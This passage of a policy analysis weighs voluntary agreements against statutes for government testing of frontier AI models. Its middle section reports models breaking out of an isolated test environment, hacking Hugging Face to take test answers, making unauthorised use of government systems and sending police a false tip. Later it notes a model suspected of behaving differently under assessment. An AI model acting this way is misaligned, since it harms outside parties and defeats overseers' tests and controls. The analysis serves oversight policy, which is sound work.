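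Bilateral agreements could require the parties to publish, for instance, a one-page summary within 30 days of launch, stating the version tested, the areas covered and the main conclusion. This duty would be hard to enforce because both parties may prefer not to publish, and a customer or legislator who isn't a party usually can't make them. Congress, however, could give outsiders a way to challenge a missing report in court.

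### Power to act on a bad result

CAISI can only warn a developer. Supporters of the agreements can reasonably argue that a warning is often enough, because most developers don't want to sell a model that government specialists consider dangerous. GPT-5.6 is the best example of this, if the "many changes" OpenAI made before the public release were substantial.

Fable 5 shows what can happen when a developer and the government disagree. By the government's account, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model, and officials turned to export rules that may not have suited the case. A statute could have provided a power designed for the purpose, with a standard of evidence and a deadline. But officials might use such a power too readily, or act on a bad test. A company that lost a month of sales because of an official mistake would want compensation, which none of the proposals described earlier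 clearly offers.

The administration has also claimed powers without explaining how it would use them. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force declared on 9 October that reporting and remedying incidents was "not optional" for any AI company, but its statement included no penalty for failing to report. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to comply anyway, but they couldn't say how large an incident has to be to count, or how many hours "immediately" means.

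### Durability across administrations

At first sight, the recent record favours bilateral agreements on this criterion. Trump revoked Biden's binding order on his first day in office, but the voluntary partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI survived. Politicians gain little by cancelling agreements that both sides find useful and few voters have heard of.

The bilateral agreements survived mostly in name, because the new administration renegotiated their terms and ended publication within about 18 months. Only a statute would have made either change difficult, and passing one may depend on the president.

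In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that an AI safety bill could probably overcome a filibuster, but that the votes to override a veto would be hard to find unless Congress watered the bill down. He suggests starting with measures that already have bipartisan support, possibly including mandatory incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protection. He also suggests using must-pass legislation, such as government funding bills, because a president can't easily veto it. By his figures, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This makes a future repeal politically risky, though voters who support safety rules in general may have no view on who should test models.

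### An intrusion that came before any launch test

Both systems usually tie testing to a launch. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows the limits of this approach. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability.

The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity. It had isolated the test environment from the internet, apart from a controlled route for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that route and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from a live database. OpenAI found no sign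 of a wider aim and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

A pre-release test would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI never intended to release it. But federal officials had examined Sol for weeks, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, about the time of the intrusion. The officials had worried mainly about whether Sol's safeguards would stop customers from misusing it. Even if they had answered that question perfectly, they wouldn't have known whether OpenAI could contain the model with its safeguards reduced.

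According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's technical report traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the intrusion, and attributed it to a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several warnings that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

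OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They wrote 91 pages about that week, but the behaviour had emerged in May, so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped it sooner.

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers training and testing. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, companies should assess the risks before a training run or evaluation and start only when their leaders are satisfied. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The guidance defines a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Some of the warnings before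 July would probably have qualified as near-misses or full incidents, and reporting them then might have led someone to intervene. But sharing this information is voluntary unless another law requires it.

Immediate reporting also depends on noticing the problem. In October, Anthropic told the Force about its models' unauthorised use of government systems. It had discovered the episodes only in late September, though at least one dated from May. According to Curi and colleagues, an Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have changed little in this case.

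Under either system, a government could close some of the gap by tying outside review to a stage of development. Review might begin when a developer first tests a model with reduced safeguards and access to tools, or when a model first passes a given score on a hacking test. CAISI could fairly quickly add this to its agreements with willing developers, and Congress could require it of the rest. Reviewing every experiment would be impractical, but one outside review could cover several runs, as the October guidance already allows for risk assessments.

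### Common minimums with negotiated details

The government could publish a short list of minimum terms for every developer and negotiate the rest. The list might require at least ten working days of access, a version of the model without safeguards, the developer's own test results and a public summary. Each developer would then agree with CAISI on where the testing happens, which staff need security clearance and how to protect trade secrets.

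This would resolve the biggest uncertainty about the current agreements, which is whether "pre-deployment testing" means the same thing at each company. It could also work without a statute, because CAISI could decline to call anything less a pre-deployment test. The obvious danger is that private exceptions become so common that the public rule has little effect. If a company with a tight launch schedule negotiates ten days down to three, the government should at least have to disclose that it granted an exception.

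### Independent assessors and the cloud comparison

The Federation of American Scientists proposal for independent assessors borrows its division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

The federal government faced a similar choice with cloud services before FedRAMP began in 2011. Agencies often assessed the same service separately, so a provider might go through several similar reviews. FedRAMP set common security requirements and let one agency reuse another's work. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022, after agencies had spent about eleven years learning what worked. This history supports starting with an executive programme and legislating later, if the risks allow that much time.

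The comparison fails in important ways. FedRAMP decides only what the government can use, so a cloud provider that fails can still sell to everyone else. A decision on whether a frontier model can be released to the public would affect the developer's whole business, so lawsuits and lobbying would be far more intense.

Cloud assessors also work from a detailed list of security controls they can check, such as data encryption. No comparable list exists that would show a model is safe, so two competent assessors could examine the same model and disagree without either having made a clear mistake. Unlike a cloud service, a model might also behave differently because an assessor is watching, as the British institute suspected GPT-6 Astra of doing.

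FedRAMP's pace would be another problem, because its reviews have often taken many months and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 just over two months after Fable 5.1. Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider also typically hires and pays its own assessor. The Federation's plan improves on both FedRAMP and the White House Accord by using research centres that don't take developers' money.

### Binding submission without a licence

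Congress could require developers to submit certain models for testing without making their release depend on government approval. A developer would submit the model and wait a fixed period, such as 20 days. It could then release the model regardless of the test results, unless officials obtained an order blocking the release under a separate procedure.

The duty would end the selection problem, because a developer couldn't withhold the model it was most worried about. The fixed period would stop a slow or understaffed agency from blocking a launch by doing nothing. Officials who wanted to stop a release would already have evidence from their own tests, and such evidence might have helped both sides in the dispute over Fable 5.

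American car safety regulation works a little like this. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and sell them without prior approval, and the regulator can test the cars later and order a recall. Unlike cars, model weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, so for open-weight models the testing period and any order would have to come before release.

Developers are free to ignore the test under this design, so critics may see it as pointless. However, a company that launched a model despite a clear written warning would be taking a large legal and commercial risk. Developers may fear that officials will use the waiting period to extract concessions, as some thought happened with GPT-5.6. Requiring a court's approval to extend the period would limit this, as would publishing every request officials make.

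The government would also need enough testers. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports the argument that the government will depend on developers' assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently. Requiring developers to submit models would make the shortage of testers more visible but wouldn't fix it. If five developers each submitted four models a year and a proper test cost $1 million (an illustrative figure), testing alone would cost $20 million a year, twice CAISI's reported budget.

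Congress could reduce that bill by letting companies do more of the work under supervision. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, Singer and colleagues call that state's version "trust but verify". Companies there design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Federal testers could repeat a sample of each developer's tests and reserve full testing for classified subjects and suspicious results. This would also partly answer Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asked in the Associated Press story what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. The sample would have to be unpredictable, though, because a developer that knew which tests officials would repeat could take less care with the others.
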